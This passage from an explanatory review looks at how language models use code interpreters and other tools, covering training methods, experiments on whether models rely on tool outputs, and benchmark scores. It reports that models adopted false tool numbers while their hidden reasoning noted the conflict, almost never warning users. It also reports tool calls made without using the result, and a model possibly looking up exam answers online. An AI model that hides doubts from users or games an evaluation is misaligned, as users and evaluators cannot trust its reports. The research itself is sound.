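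With ASPO, training stayed stable. On AIME 2025, the first program moved from about token 4,000 to about token 1,000, and the average number of code runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the ordinary model used no code in 4 of 16 attempts and made a median of two calls, while the ASPO model used code in all 16 and made a median of 13. Lin and Xu read many of the responses and found no pointless programs written just to earn the bonus.

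Accuracy did not change, however. The paper presents this as a success because the method altered the model's behaviour without harming its results. But the researchers had hoped that early code would open up new ways of solving problems. On this test the additional runs did not increase the number of problems solved, so a developer who pays for each run would have little reason to want them.

Bai and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning with a code tool can be unstable. They address this by building up tool use gradually and balancing exploration against stability.

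### Choosing between text and code

Mathematics contests offer little evidence about when to use code, because code is useful for so many of their problems. *R1-Code-Interpreter* covers a wider range, with 144 reasoning and planning tasks involving logic, space, ordering, optimisation, search and mathematics. Whether code or prose works better depends on the task, its difficulty and the model, and the question seldom indicates which to choose. Choosing code also doesn't help if the program merely contains an answer that the model has already worked out in prose.

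The researchers used 107 tasks for training and kept 37 for testing. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produce trajectories under several prompts, some of which required a switch between text and code. They used about 6,500 correct trajectories as examples for imitation, then applied reinforcement learning. A correct outcome earned a reward of 1. Following the required format throughout added 0.1, failing to do so subtracted 0.1, and taking more than six turns also subtracted 0.1. The last rule discourages long series of programs, whereas ASPO encourages them.

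Ordinary GRPO worked poorly on this mixture. Training on a single task raised the average score by as much as 27.4 points, but training on all 107 raised it by only 3.3. Many questions were too hard or too easy to teach the model anything. If p is the chance of a correct answer and G the number of attempts, the expected squared difference between a reward and its group's mean is

p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G)

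The chance that a group contains both right and wrong attempts is largest when p, the model's probability of getting an attempt right, is one half, and zero when p is 0 or 1. The training used groups of five attempts. A model that is right one time in ten gets all five wrong in 59% of groups and learns nothing from those groups. At p = 0.5, only 6% of groups are all right or all wrong.

They therefore measured p for each question in advance, from 20 answers produced with four strategies: text only, code only, a free choice between the two, and a free choice guided by a second copy of the model. Training began with the quarter of questions whose p was closest to one half and added another quarter in each of three later stages. This raised the average gain from reinforcement learning, across models of three sizes, from 3.4 to 9.3 points, though the last quarter of questions contributed little.

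The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 37 test tasks rose from 44.1% to 72.4%. GPT-4o, the much larger model it had imitated, scored 58.6% in text and 70.9% with OpenAI's interpreter. Most of the smaller model's improvement seems to come from that imitation, judging by the average gain from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the examples helped very little. Training on examples that mixed text and code helped more than training on the same number of examples that used only one of them.

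In one test problem, the model had to rearrange three stacks of lettered blocks by moving one top block at a time. It first wrote a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it can before trying another, and the program hit the 60-second limit. The model then switched to A*, a search method that tries promising moves first, and found a solution. It wrote a third program to check that every move was legal. Such checks became much more common during reinforcement learning, though the reward did not require them. On most problems, the model ran code fewer than four times.

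### Thinking in code

In May 2026, Hwang and colleagues went beyond the choice between text and code and criticized trajectories that alternate between the two for three reasons. First, the model often finishes a derivation in prose and runs code only to confirm it, as Lin and Xu had observed. Second, a number that the model miscalculates in prose can end up as a constant in the next program, and the interpreter cannot detect the mistake. Third, the prose often describes an algorithm step by step, and the program then repeats it.

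Their method, THINC (for "thinking in code"), allows prose only at the start. A trajectory has the form

(q, t1, c1, o1, c2, o2, ..., cN, oN, a)

which is the usual sequence without t2 to tN. The model reads the question q, writes a short plan t1, and from then on produces only programs until it gives the answer a. It reads each output before writing the next program.

Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking to imitate examples produced by a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, from a prompt with three demonstrations. They kept the 12,200 examples in which the answer was correct, there were at least three programs, every program ran without an error, and the plan took up less than half of the tokens. They then applied GRPO with eight attempts per problem, and dropped a problem once the model solved it every time.

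One of the contest problems is to count the whole numbers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for two different positive whole numbers a and b. In its plan, the 4B model rewrote the expression as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1 and chose to try all the possibilities. The first program printed 70. Four more programs corrected the loop, counted odd and even results, repeated the count using the rewritten expression, and listed the 30 numbers that cannot occur. A few lines of prose can also give the answer. A number n qualifies if n + 1 is the product of two different factors greater than 1. Of the 74 composite numbers up to 101, only 4, 9, 25 and 49 have no such factors, which leaves 70.

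Imitation alone made both models worse. The 4B model fell from 65.0% to 48.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 78.1%, averaged over the five contests and collections:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| THINC-4B | 78.1% ± 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, prose only | 75.2% ± 5.1 |
| ASTER-4B, alternating prose and code | 73.8% ± 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to work in the THINC format | 64.7% ± 4.7 |
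| ReTool-32B | 50.7% ± 5.9 |

The 1.7B model went from 32.2% to 42.8% over the whole process. The comparison with ASTER is the most useful for judging the format, because ASTER and THINC-4B both started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking and went through similar training. THINC-4B scored higher on all five problem sets and wrote slightly shorter responses (13,500 tokens against 15,400). But its lead averaged only about 4 points and was close to 1 point on two of the sets, and the error ranges overlap. The larger gain over the untrained model combines the effects of the format, the examples and the reinforcement learning.

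The format also doesn't fully remove the problems it is meant to solve. The prompt for the training examples required Qwen3.5-27B to put its reasoning into comments, which are notes in the code that Python ignores, so some prose remains between calculations. The prompt also included the rule that each program starts without the variables of earlier ones, so the model had to copy earlier results into the new code. Those results now came from Python instead of from arithmetic in prose, but the model could still miscopy them.

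THINC-4B can recover from errors without writing prose between programs. Hwang and colleagues looked at trajectories in which the first few programs all failed. After three failures in a row, THINC-4B reached the right answer in at least 64% of cases, and after five in 33.3%. ASTER did so in 52.1% of cases after one failure and 18.5% after five. The models failed on different sets of problems, so some of the difference may reflect how hard those problems were. THINC's examples contained no failed programs, so the model must have learned much of this ability during reinforcement learning or brought it from its earlier training.

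The researchers tested only these two small models, and only on contest mathematics. They also found that the final answer had appeared in the output of at least one program in 99.2% of cases for THINC-4B, 88.4% for ReTool and 74.3% for rStar2-Agent, another model trained with code. A match can occur without the model using the output.

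## Whether the model uses the output it receives

A model's final answer can match a program's output, as it does in 99.2% of THINC-4B's trajectories, without the model having relied on that output. The model may have settled on its answer first and run the code to confirm it. A tool call alone is weaker evidence of reliance, since it shows only that a program ran. Researchers test for reliance by removing the tool or changing its output and checking whether the answer changes.

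### Taking the tool away and corrupting its outputs

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang and colleagues did both with six models that crop and enlarge parts of an image. Five request a crop through a fixed interface, and the sixth, Thyme, writes code to make one.

To remove the tool, the researchers kept each model's weights and gave it a prompt that did not mention cropping. To corrupt the outputs, they let the model ask for crops as usual but returned a piece of the same shape from a random place in the image. These are the results on V*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs:

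| | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Reached the call limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes did as well with random crops as with the crops it requested. Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models did far worse with random crops than with no tool, so the loss of useful detail can't fully explain their drop in accuracy. These models often wrote in their reasoning that the crop did not match the request. They then requested another, and in many cases reached the limit on tool calls without giving an answer. Forcing an answer at that point recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The drop therefore reflects both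 missing evidence and the models' reaction to a tool that seemed broken, so it overstates how much their answers normally depend on the crops.

Thyme is the only model in the table that writes code, and its result may have a simpler explanation. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) inspected Thyme's trajectories and found that fewer than 10% called an image tool. If the same was true in this experiment, there were few outputs to corrupt.

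### The effect of one output

For the third intervention, Wang and colleagues replaced a single crop and left everything before it unchanged. They did not wait for the model to finish. Instead, they added the marker that opens an answer and read the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question. From these they calculated a gap:

g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

The gap runs from −1, for complete confidence in a wrong option, to 1, for complete confidence in the right one. They measured it before the call, after the real crop, and after a random crop in its place. The effect of the output, which they call Visual Evidence Gain, is

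VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before)

The two g_before terms cancel, so VEG is simply g_real − g_random. The longer form is useful because its second bracket shows how much the gap grows when the model makes a call and gets nothing relevant back. On V*, the averages per call were:

| | Growth with the real crop | Growth with a random crop | VEG | Calls with a VEG near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
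| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

DeepEyes became much more confident in the right option after a call, but an irrelevant crop produced almost nine-tenths of that increase. For Qwen3-VL-8B, nearly all of the increase came from the content of the crop. In 64% of its calls, the gap was already above 0.95, so the crop could add hardly anything. In the others, the average VEG was 0.55. In trajectories that ended with a wrong answer, its average VEG was −0.20, so the real crops had pushed it away from the right option.

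Wang and colleagues then sorted whole trajectories. In the group they call "Calling Without Looking", either the gap exceeded 0.95 before the first call or no crop had a VEG of 0.01 or more. This group contained 73% of DeepEyes' trajectories on V*, 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 35% of Mini-o3's. In about 58% of these trajectories, the model had already written its final answer before the call. It had done so in about 28% of the trajectories they call calibrated, in which at least one crop mattered and the model stopped calling in good time. Calibrated trajectories made up only 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's total but accounted for all of the 6.9 points that it gained from having the tool.

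"Calling Without Looking" is a harsh name for some of these calls. A bookkeeper who is sure of a total may still check it on a calculator, and the check is worth making for the rare case where the two disagree. A random crop can't show whether a model would notice a disagreement, because it contains no evidence against the model's answer. Testing that requires an output that contradicts the answer.

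### CodeV

Wang and colleagues suspect that the model leaves its crops unused because of how it was trained. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether or not it used the crops. They did not test this, but Hou and colleagues had already trained a model with a different reward.

CodeV, a model with 7 billion parameters, writes Python to crop and otherwise process images. During reinforcement learning, it received a reward for correct answers and a smaller one when a second model judged that the tool's output contained something useful for the question. The second model received the question and the output but not CodeV's reasoning. On V*, CodeV both answered correctly and made at least one relevant crop on 68.0% of questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes. The two models had the same overall accuracy, 84.8%.

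A relevant crop, like a matching number, doesn't prove that the model used it. Hou and colleagues therefore tried four ways of spoiling every output: masking the image, replacing it with noise, replacing it with a crop from elsewhere, and removing it. The table gives the lowest and highest share of V* questions on which each model's behaviour changed.

| | Reasoning changed | Later tool calls changed | Final answer changed |
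|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner | 17–40% | 3–18% | 1–4% |
| DeepEyes | 3–6% | 0–1% | 5–6% |
| CodeV | 79–90% | 24–51% | 8–10% |

The researchers conclude that CodeV relies on its tool outputs. The first two columns support this, because the model evidently reads the crops and reacts when they are useless. But at least 90% of its final answers stayed the same. According to Hou and colleagues, CodeV often switched to another route, such as reasoning in text or answering directly. A second route makes the model more robust, but it also means that a record with a good crop followed by a correct answer does not show that the model needed the crop.

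### Handing the decision rule to a tool

Image questions make it hard to say what the answer should be after an output changes. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using text tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into the answer. In one, a model grades a chemistry student by marking six to eight weighted statements true or false and then giving a score. If the researchers flip one of the marks, the rule determines what the new score should be. The other tasks are checking claims with a list of yes-or-no questions, checking statements against a table with a query, and predicting a Python function's output by writing down its variables step by step.

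The researchers measured how often a model's answer followed from its own intermediate result, and how often the answer followed both from that result and, after they edited it, from the edited version. The gap between the two percentages indicates how many answers only appeared to depend on the intermediate steps. It averaged 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, predicted outputs that matched its own traces 74% of the time, but its predictions matched both the original trace and, after the edit, the edited one only 16% of the time. It could presumably work out the output from the function itself, and did so instead of using the edited trace. Ignoring the edit made the prediction more accurate if the edit introduced an error, but it would frustrate anyone who edits a model's working and expects the answer to change accordingly.

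In a second experiment, eight models wrote a tool call such as `tool([True, False, True])` instead of applying the rule themselves. The tool's output counted as the answer, so a model could go wrong only in what it passed to the tool. In most combinations of model and task, the gap fell below 3 points. For Qwen-3 8B, it fell from 63 points to 3 or fewer on the fact-checking task. Two small models, Gemma-2 2B and Falcon-3 3B, still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on the chemistry scores, perhaps because they struggled to write the marks as a list.

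So most of the models passed on the values they were given, even after someone had changed them. This matters because a program can return a wrong answer if the model gives it wrong numbers. But the experiment does not test whether a model accepts the tool's result. As in PAL, that result was the answer, and the model could not overrule it. A model can also have a small gap despite poor results. Llama-3.2 3B failed the table task in the first experiment both before and after the edit, so its gap was zero.

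Somov and colleagues also told models that someone might have edited the intermediate result and that this result took priority over the original question. This had little consistent effect. A teacher who corrects a mark and wants the score to change would do better to have software add up the marks.

None of these experiments tested Python as a calculator. Wang and colleagues studied image crops, nearly all of them made without code. Hou and colleagues used code, but only to produce images, and Somov and colleagues used a ready-made function rather than programs the models wrote. The same methods would work for calculations, because a researcher can replace a printed number as easily as a picture, but the percentages would probably differ. A model that crops an image has usually seen the whole image already, and the six models in the table above each got at least 80% of V* right without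 a tool. By contrast, when Tong and colleagues had models work out the results of their own correct programs themselves, the models were wrong about two times in three, so ignoring the interpreter's output would reduce their accuracy far more.

### A calculator that gives wrong results

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on an interpreter's output is to make that output false. Sun, Min and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Tools Fail* (June 2024), using a calculator instead of an interpreter. They gave five models 300 short arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a wrong answer attributed to a calculator. To produce the wrong answers, they changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. Accuracy fell by as much as 47% compared with the models' best results without a calculator. Many models copied the false result and invented a justification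 for it, although GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 mostly coped with a flipped sign.

Most of the models did better when the prompt warned that the tool could be wrong and asked them to check it. When the models reasoned step by step, this prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

In September 2026, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, repeated the idea with current models and programs that really ran. Fourteen models had to evaluate 300 expressions, 50 each for addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. After each successful run, the researchers replaced every number o in the printed output with either

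o′ = s · o · r or o′ = s · o / r

where s is 1 or −1 and r is between 1.01 and 2. With r = 1.05 and no change of sign, the savings program would print 3,913.43 instead of 3,727.08.

On average, the models gave the false number as their answer in 35.5% of cases. That alone does not show excessive trust, because people use tools for sums they can't do themselves. The researchers therefore looked separately at problems that a model had solved without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The models gave the false number on 33.5% of those.

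| | Correct without the tool | False number adopted | Adopted on problems it could solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 42.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.3% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% |

Skill at arithmetic doesn't explain the differences. GPT-5.4-nano solved as many problems by itself as Gemini 3.7 Flash, but accepted false numbers seven times as often.

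Believing Python is usually sensible, however. Suppose a model's own arithmetic is right 85% of the time, which is about the average in this test, and an interpreter misprints one result in a thousand. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of the interpreter are

(0.999 × 0.15) / (0.001 × 0.85) ≈ 176 to 1

A model can reasonably accept a result that is 5% too high from a tool that almost never fails. Accepting an obvious error is harder to justify, yet models still adopted the false number in 24.5% of cases when r was between about 2 and 101. They were less likely to accept a number with the wrong sign. When the sign was right, they accepted about half of the false numbers, even on problems they could solve.

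In practice, the program is more likely to be at fault. Sun and colleagues point out that most errors from deterministic tools come from the model's input. If the program is right only 85% of the time, the odds in the calculation above fall to 1 to 1, and the model has no reason to prefer the output. Bai and colleagues found that a wrong program that runs without an error can end the reasoning too early, because its result looks valid. An error message can help more because it prompts the model to revise. In their tests, 39.4% of correct responses contained at least one program that failed to run.

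### Doubts that never reach the user

Yang and colleagues also examined what models wrote before they gave a false number. Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning was available, mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these cases and wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across the code and web-search tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content included a warning to the user about it, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer.

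Most models also ran more code when the outputs were false, which suggests they were checking. Running the same program again would not have helped much, since the fault would still be there. Printing an obvious sum such as 2 + 2 would have exposed it, because with r = 1.05 the interpreter would have returned 4.2.

The researchers also found a difference between true and false outputs in the internal activity of three open models. They trained a simple classifier on the activity just after the first output. Given one run with a true output and one with a false output, it correctly distinguished them at least 99% of the time. The researchers then shifted that activity during generation, in the direction that separated false outputs from true ones. A mild shift made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false numbers and answer more accurately, but the strongest shift reduced all three models' accuracy even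 when the outputs were true.

Some instructions moderately reduced how often models adopted false numbers. With the ordinary prompt, six models adopted 40.2% of them. The rate fell to 30.4% when the models were told to check conflicting results with further tool calls, and to 31.2% when they were told to compare results with what they already knew. Accuracy with true outputs stayed above 99% under both instructions. Asking the models to report conflicts to the user hardly changed the rate (38.6%).

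How the number reached the model mattered much more. The same six models adopted only 1.8% of the false numbers when the user supplied them in the question, and 3.8% when they appeared under a heading for background information. Some of this difference may come from whether the model had a tool to call, which also varied between the conditions. A model given a number may work out the sum itself, whereas one that has written a program may rely on the program to do it. Either way, how often a model rejects a user's false figures is a poor guide to how often it will reject false figures from its own code.

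### Correct outputs that models ignore

Models also commonly make the opposite mistake, following their own reasoning when a program's output contradicts it. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied existing open models trained to solve mathematics problems with Python, including ReTool. A language model read more than 32,000 trajectories and noted where the written reasoning contradicted a program's output. Among trajectories with a wrong final answer, 40% to 60% contained such a contradiction, and in over half of those the model went with its own reasoning.

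The model sometimes rejected correct output. One problem asks for a², where a is the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The squared distance is x² + (x²/2 − 9)², which is smallest at x² = 16, where it equals 17. The model's reasoning gave 18, which is the squared distance to a point where the curve crosses the x-axis. Its program printed 17, but the model still answered 18.

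Xu and colleagues call this "Tool Ignored". They tested four models on four sets of problems, and it accounted for at least 15% of the errors in each of the 16 combinations. For a model that gets 80% of problems right, 15% of errors would be 3% of all problems. The share of errors also depends on how a language model, which was given the correct answer, sorted the trajectories.

The prompts may have encouraged some of this. The prompt for SimpleTIR, another model in the study, describes the result of running code as only auxiliary and adds that "you can choose to believe or not believe it".

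### Correct answers that models give up

In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions in science and other subjects, with Python and Wikipedia as tools, and measured the probability of the correct option before and after each tool result. On average the tools helped. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, this probability rose by 17 points.

The researchers then compared the model's confidence in the correct option before a tool result with the confidence that models typically had after one in similar cases. A tool result turned a correct answer into a wrong one 0.5% of the time when the model's earlier confidence was no higher than that typical level, and 15.2% of the time when it was higher. In the latter cases, the probability of the correct option fell by 11 points on average.

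Part of this is inevitable, because a model that starts near 100% can only go down. To estimate how large that part is, Zhao and colleagues kept each starting point and shuffled the changes between questions. In the cases where the earlier confidence was the higher of the two, the correct option fell from above 50% to below it in 15.3% of real changes and 6.1% of shuffled ones. The shuffled figure rose to 10.2% when they shuffled only among questions from the same benchmark and of similar difficulty. This stricter comparison leaves roughly a third of the drops unexplained.

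This can also happen when the tool is right. One question asks for C(85, 82), the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. Both 98,770 and C(85, 3) are correct, and one option combined the two. The model gave that option a probability of over 99%. It then ran Python, which correctly printed 98,770 for both C(85, 82) and C(85, 3) and confirmed that they were equal. The model then switched to the option with only the number, reasoning that a single value was more direct, and gave it a probability of 99%.

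Zhao and colleagues describe such changes with a formula in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If η is the log-odds of the correct answer before the tool result, and ν the log-odds that the result supports, the model ends up at

ρ = η + λ(ν − η)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the tool. They prove that if η is at least as high as the expected ν, the best λ is zero. For example, take a model that is 95% sure of the correct answer and a tool result that supports it at 80%. With λ = 0.5, the model's confidence drops to 90%, although both sources favour the same answer.

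This follows from the choice to average the two. If the 80% came from separate evidence, the usual rule of probability would multiply the odds, 19 to 1 by 4 to 1, which gives 76 to 1 and raises the confidence to almost 99%. The theorem therefore describes what happens to a model that averages, and doesn't mean that confident models should disregard their tools. The evidence is seldom fully separate, though, because the same model usually writes both the reasoning and the program.

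In another experiment, the researchers took cases in which a tool result had misled a model, wrote the misleading point as a short clue, and put that clue into several prompts without running any tool. On average, models that had been confident and correct switched to a wrong answer 49.8% of the time when the prompt presented the clue as a tool result, 44.1% when it presented the clue as background, and 69.2% when the clue was part of a reflection on the answer. With an instruction that limited how much the tool should count, the rate was 19.1%. These rates are high because the researchers selected cases that had already gone wrong. The difference between a tool result and background was small here, whereas Yang and colleagues found a large one, perhaps because no model in this experiment had called a tool itself.

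### How both mistakes can be common

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Xu and colleagues looked for wrong answers where the output had been correct, while Zhao and colleagues looked for cases where the model first believed the correct answer and then dropped it. Their tasks also differ. One group used mathematics problems with open answers, and the other used multiple-choice questions and combined the results for Python and Wikipedia.

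The same model could reject correct tool outputs as often as it abandons its own correct answers for wrong outputs. Suppose its reasoning and its tool disagree 100 times, and the tool is right in 70 of these cases and the reasoning in the other 30. If the model uses the tool's answer 70% of the time, at random, then on average it rejects 21 correct outputs, abandons 21 correct answers of its own, and is right 58 times. Always using the tool's answer would make it right 70 times. To do better than that, the model would have to recognise cases where the tool is wrong. A general instruction to trust tools more, or less, reduces one mistake and increases the other.

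In Zhao and colleagues' data, human reviewers examined 240 wrong answers given with a tool. They judged that the model's answer contradicted the tool's evidence in 34.6% of cases, and that the model misread correct evidence in another 15.0%, as in the C(85, 82) case.

### Choosing between the reasoning and the output

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration (ATTC), uses the model's confidence in its program to decide how far to trust the result. At each token of the code, the system notes the probability of the most likely token. It then takes the geometric mean over all n tokens:

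C = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(1/n)

If C is at least 0.96, the system adds a sentence to the model's reasoning that expresses confidence in the code and tells the model to believe the result. If C is lower, the added sentence tells the model to consider improving the code or changing its approach. A program of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a C of 0.99. If one of those tokens had a probability of 0.5 instead, C would be 0.957, and the system would add the second sentence.

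ATTC needs no training. It raised the average score on five sets of mathematics problems by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models. ReTool-32B gained the most, from 61.7% to 69.2%. Token use fell by 5% to 11% in the four models for which the researchers report it. Accuracy fell when the researchers set the threshold so low that the model always trusted Python's output, so the benefit doesn't come just from making models trust it more. Any threshold from 0.93 to 0.98 worked well. The method can still fail when the model confidently writes a program that solves the wrong problem.

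Zhao and colleagues' remedy is called CASE. It has the model answer each question twice, once with tools and once without, and measures how settled each answer is. If H is the entropy of the final probabilities over the options and there are m options, the certainty is

c = 1 − H / log m

With four options, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a certainty of 0.88, while 60%, 40%, 0% and 0% give 0.51. If the two answers differ, CASE takes the more certain one. With a larger budget, it samples more answers from whichever side has weaker support.

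With one answer produced with tools and one without, CASE scored 2.0 to 3.8 points higher than choosing between them at random. The gain shrank to between 1.4 and 1.8 points when the budget allowed eight answers of each kind. Depending on the model, CASE kept the correct answer in 60% to 81% of the cases where only the attempt without tools was right, and in 51% to 71% of those where only the attempt with tools was right. In more than 40% of disagreements, both answers were wrong.

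CASE depends on models being less certain of wrong answers than of right ones, but often they aren't. In 98.2% of cases where models gave a wrong answer that the tool's evidence contradicted or was irrelevant to, they assigned that answer a probability of at least 80%.

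## What a correct run leaves unchecked

A successful run proves only that the interpreter could carry out the instructions. If a model compounds the saver's interest yearly instead of monthly, Python returns 3,700.61 instead of 3,727.08 and raises no error. The answer is then about 26 dollars too low, even if the model copies the output perfectly.

### Errors with and without a message

Crashes and timeouts are hard to overlook, because the model gets no result and can try again.

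Other mistakes leave no trace in the output. The table shows five kinds, using the same savings account.

| Error | What happens | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formalisation | The program compounds yearly | 3,700.61 | 3,727.08 |
| Wrong constant | The model types 2050 instead of 2500 | 3,056.21 | 3,727.08 |
| Rounding | The program shortens the monthly rate to 0.0033 | 3,712.25 | 3,727.08 |
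| Search over too small a range | The program compares the account with a rival's for 60 months | The rival is always ahead | The rival is ahead for 92 months |
| Misread result | The model reports the balance as the interest earned | 3,727.08 | 1,227.08 |

In the fourth row, the rival bank pays only 3% but adds 200 dollars at the start. That puts its customers ahead for more than seven years, so a five-year comparison ends before the month when the order changes.

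These errors need different checks. Comparing the program's numbers with those in the question exposes the 2050, and rerunning the program with more decimal places exposes the rounding. Neither check catches a misread result, because the program is correct and the mistake is in the sentence the model writes afterwards.

A longer search would settle the comparison between the two banks, but no search can check every case when a question covers infinitely many. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A program that stops at 39 finds no exception, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

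Wrong formalisation is the hardest error for the model to detect while it is working. A careful model might check its result with a second program that adds 4% to the balance ten times in a loop, but that program also prints 3,700.61 because it rests on the same misunderstanding. Agreement between two programs is good evidence against a typing mistake, but only weak evidence that either one answers the question.

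Sometimes a question can be read in two ways, and each reading gives a different program. *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (Nath, Graf and colleagues, 2026) uses school algebra problems, including one about George, who rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3. The trip takes six hours, and the problem asks how far he went. The paper's equation, x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, makes x the one-way distance, about 15.7 miles. A reader could just as well think that George went 31.3 miles, there and back, and Python would print either number without an error.

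To see where answers go wrong, the researchers gave five models problems as stories, as equations and as equations in words. In one condition, a model had to reply with only Python between fixed markers and store its result in a particular variable. The researchers separated three outcomes that a benchmark would normally count together as wrong: replies that broke these format rules, programs that crashed or ran out of time, and programs that ran but computed a wrong result. Models differed in which kind was most common. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly broke the format rules, often with correct or nearly correct reasoning, and stricter software around the model or a second request might have rescued many of those replies. When a program runs but computes a wrong result, there is no error to trigger a second request, and most of the faulty programs in Tong and colleagues' experiment failed this way.

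A model can also turn a visible error into a hidden one. Suppose it writes the following for the saver who uploaded a file:

```python
try:
    rate = float(open("rate.txt").read())
except Exception:
    rate = 0.04
```

Python would normally stop if the file were missing or contained the text "4%", but this code silently uses a rate that the model remembered or made up. Code like this is a sensible way to keep a website running, but it is dangerous in a calculation that nobody will inspect.

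### Scores with and without tools

Most mathematics and science benchmarks score a model that uses tools only on its final answer, which software or another model compares with a key. This method catches any of the five errors in the table that changes the answer, but it works only for questions that someone has already solved. It also gives full marks to a model whose mistakes cancel out or whose search happened to cover enough cases.

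Laboratories often report scores with and without tools separately because the two describe different things. Without tools, the score reflects the weights and whatever the model can work out in writing. With tools, it also reflects which tools the laboratory connected, how long they could run and how well the model used them. The difference between the scores is a net figure. If b is the share of questions a model gets right only with tools, and c the share it gets right only without them, then

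score with tools − score without tools = b − c

If tools raise a model's accuracy by 5 percentage points, they could have corrected 5% of its answers and made none wrong, or corrected 12% and made 7% wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires the results for each question with and without tools.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects, is the test for which laboratories have most often published both scores. R&D World (2026) compiled these figures in June from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI:

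| | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

The gain was smallest for the model that did best without tools, partly because a better model misses fewer questions that tools could help it answer. As a share of the questions each model missed without tools, the net gain was between 13% and 18%, a much narrower range. With 2,500 questions, chance can move each score up or down by about 2 points, so Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were effectively tied when both had tools.

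These differences reflect more than the interpreter. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview on the benchmark of the same name, reports that the model "with tools" could search the web, fetch web pages, run code, and call the other tools from code. It could also compress its context every 50,000 tokens and continue up to a total of 3 million. Many of the questions test specialised knowledge, for which a search engine may help more than Python. To isolate the interpreter's effect, a laboratory would have to test the same model with neither tool, with code only, with search only, and with both, under the same token limit.

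Web access also lets a model look up the answers, so it requires precautions that an interpreter without a network connection does not. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer online. Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong.

By autumn, the laboratories' product pages no longer gave exam scores without tools. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists only scores with tools: 74.2% for Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, 65.6% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does the same, with 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Fable 5.1. A reader can rank these models as complete systems but cannot tell how much any of them gained from its tools. The Fable scores also only approximate the Fable models' own performance, because Anthropic ran the tests with its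 safeguards on, and these pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to other Claude models.

Several older tests can no longer show whether a tool helps. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest used in many of the training studies, GPT-5.2 scored 100% both with and without tools in late 2025, according to Overchat AI, a chatbot service. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% without tools and 100% with them, a difference of one and a half of the contest's 30 problems. When a model already scores 100% without tools, an interpreter can't raise its score, even if it would help a great deal on harder problems.

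GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, hardly separates leading models either. The six in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a gap of about seven questions. OpenAI also says Astra has saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, with a score of 98%. That test still separates other models (Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%), but it has almost no room to measure improvement over Astra. Humanity's Last Exam still has room, and Astra and Fable 5.2 are 17 points apart on it.

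### Right answers with weaker arguments

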